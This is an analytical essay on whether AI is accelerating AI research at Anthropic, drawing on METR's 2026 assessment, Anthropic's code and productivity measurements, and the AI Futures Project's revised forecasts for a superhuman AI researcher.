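A lab's internal records are better evidence of a research feedback loop than its release dates, because launch timing doesn't affect them. They cover unreleased models. They also show how quickly computing power and staff have grown, so an analyst can try to separate AI's contribution from the effects of a larger budget. Labs published very little of this information before 2026. In November, METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, published an assessment of Anthropic after eleven weeks of access to the company.

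Adding Anthropic's newest internal models to the chart raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

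### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's AI, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

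METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR made. METR is uncertain how scores on well-specified tasks relate to usefulness in the wider world, and notes that many of Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for Anthropic's models.

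The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its choices in the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Over a year, the low estimate would mean about five weeks of extra progress at the old rate, and the high estimate almost two years. The 95 per cent interval is narrower because it assumes a single set of choices.

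When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Epoch's public scores also suggest a speedup, but its size is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 150 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 less than a year later. That is a rate of 25 points a year, or 1.8 times the trend of 14 points a year for the best models from any lab. About four of the 24 points brought Anthropic up to that trend, and about three may come from Epoch's changes to the index. Without those seven points, Anthropic's rate would be 1.3 times the trend.

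Fable 5.2, the first public model well above Epoch's trend, came out four days after METR published its assessment, so Anthropic had probably finished the model while METR's staff were still at the company. Anyone relying on public scores would have seen the clearest sign of acceleration only after METR had completed its work.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's help alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause.

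Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's speedup still depended on people, so it is evidence for the modest loop that Mollick had in mind.

The 80 per cent figure has already met a serious objection. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this with a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

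software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra computing power is counted separately. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of their combined growth, measured in logarithms, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent.

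METR's finding about training compute may not answer this objection, because a lab can run many more experiments without its main training runs growing any faster. The answer depends on how much computing power Anthropic added for research and on what counts as AI's contribution. If the extra experiments were worth running only because AI had made the researchers faster, the loop caused them indirectly. But a loop that needs more chips in every round is easier to slow down than one that runs on software alone, so Tadepalli favours regulations that restrict computing power for research.

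If METR is right about AI's share, Anthropic's researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If growth in training compute stays the same, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

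Labour is only one of the inputs to better algorithms. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour has to grow by the square of the desired speedup. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore takes about 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure, but both numbers are very rough.

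### The redactions and the August risk report

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. According to Cotra, it also includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI.

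The full evidence might not have settled the question anyway. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that on trust. They have some reason to trust METR, since it took no money for the work and criticised Anthropic openly, although it acknowledged that such criticism could lose it access to companies in future.

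Some of that criticism concerned Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, because reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9.

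The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. As Cotra describes the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its filing for the stock-market listing, Anthropic first said that it might imminently meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

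### Code output and self-reported productivity

Anthropic had published its own evidence in June, in *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times its 2024 level. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

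One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. People also use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work if nobody would have spent that long on them.

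A more basic reason is that coding is only part of research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, an AI that made it instantaneous would only double the researcher's speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. This limit is called Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, since its staff struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Researchers can get more than a doubling if they change how they work, for example by writing code for several experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. In a common economic model, coding and thinking are equally important, and research output is the product of their square roots. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person. The table applies Cotra's two steps to that figure, assuming that computing power for experiments hasn't increased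 and that software normally provides half to two-thirds of all progress.

| Quantity, compared with before AI | If all the code is as useful as before | If half of the code is padding |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | 4 times |
| Research work per person | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| Speed of software progress | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Speed of overall progress | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |

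An eightfold rise in code output could thus mean that overall progress is only 20 to 50 per cent faster. These figures are for the second quarter of 2026, so they don't contradict METR's higher estimate for October, when researchers had better models.

Researchers' own estimates of their productivity are less reliable than they may appear, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The same caution applies to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March, which Cotra's two steps convert to overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

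METR (2026) raised this problem in May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. That report relied on a different staff survey, about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. METR also thought that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

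Tests of research judgement bear more directly on how far automation can go, because people still do some of the work of choosing what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had made a poor choice and asked various Claude models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. It rated Opus 4.5's answer above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because it comes only from moments when they had chosen badly.

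In September Anthropic began to report how much of its AI research and development AI was leading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish the share of research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development. If leading a task means automating it, Davidson's guesses from 2023 imply that this would speed up research by a factor of about 1.4 or 1.5. The estimate leaves out any help that Claude gives with the other 74 per cent, but it may be too high if Claude leads mostly the easier tasks.

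OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, provides similar evidence. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. But OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't increase as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

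These measurements support Mollick's belief that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Showing that the two companies differed from their rivals would require the same figures from Google, Meta and others.

### Did shorter intervals or faster research come first?

Anthropic's release intervals began to shrink well before October 2025, when the speedup that METR measured started. In Segreto's count, the average interval more than halved between 2024 and 2025, and most of 2025 lies within METR's baseline period, so the speedup can't have caused that first halving.

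AI might still have helped halve the release interval. Anthropic's engineers were already merging more code in 2025, so METR's baseline may include some early help from AI. In that case, METR's factor of two would understate how much AI had sped up progress in total. But there is little evidence that this early help was enough to halve the interval.

| Period | Anthropic's release intervals | Speed of progress | Main causes of faster progress |
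|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to October 2025 | Average fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 | METR's baseline | – |
| Late 2025 to mid-2026 | 49 days between best models, 36 between all models | Faster than baseline | A mixture, with non-AI factors important at first |
| Mid-2026 to November 2026 | 77 days between best models, 22 between all models | About twice the baseline | Mostly AI, by METR's estimate |

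Shorter intervals and faster progress coincided in late 2025 and early 2026. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by two and a half months and had more than twice its time horizon, a jump that Cotra had not expected so soon (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, and Lorica adds that these factors probably played a larger role then than they do now. If so, the feedback loop was still fairly weak when release dates looked most like evidence of it.

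In the autumn, by contrast, AI had become the main reason for the faster progress, according to METR's estimate. But the interval between Anthropic's best models had grown, and the interval between all its models had shrunk mainly because the company staggered its launches.

Release dates may also lag behind changes in research speed. If a model takes six months to train, test and launch, faster research in the summer of 2026 would affect releases mostly in early 2027. Anthropic's decisions to postpone its next pretraining run and pause general releases will make the release record for those months hard to interpret.

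### The AI Futures Project's new forecasts

METR's assessment had a large effect on forecasts of the takeoff itself. Five days after METR published it, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's predictions much earlier. The update focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone that a company reaches, roughly, when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone sooner than any of his co-authors, gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In November, he and all his co-authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

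The most important evidence was METR's estimate, from which Lifland and colleagues also derived a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 per cent. They then used several methods to estimate when the milestone would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
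|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each additional point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if AI software can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips | Some time in 2027 |
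| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-times speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the methods give a date in 2027, but they are far from independent. Several use METR's estimate, and others use Anthropic's own reports on automation or productivity. If METR overestimated AI's share, or if Tadepalli is right about computing power for research, several of the dates would move later together.

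The February estimate comes from the same model that had given such a low probability to the observed speedup. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Its prediction also depends on how quickly AI's contribution grew. When they required the simulations to match a speedup of only 1.2 times in May as well as 1.7 in November, the predicted date moved later, because the speedup was growing faster than that in most simulations that reached 1.7 by November.

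Some of the surprise at METR's figure came from low forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 times in its September documentation for Opus 5.5. He thinks METR's figure roughly confirmed what the labs had been saying.

The new forecasts share features with both sides of the old takeoff debate. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it does, the final stage, from superhuman researchers to superhuman performance at nearly everything, would probably take months, as in a fast takeoff. But at least a year of measurable acceleration would come first, giving the kind of warning that Christiano expected and Yudkowsky doubted people would get.
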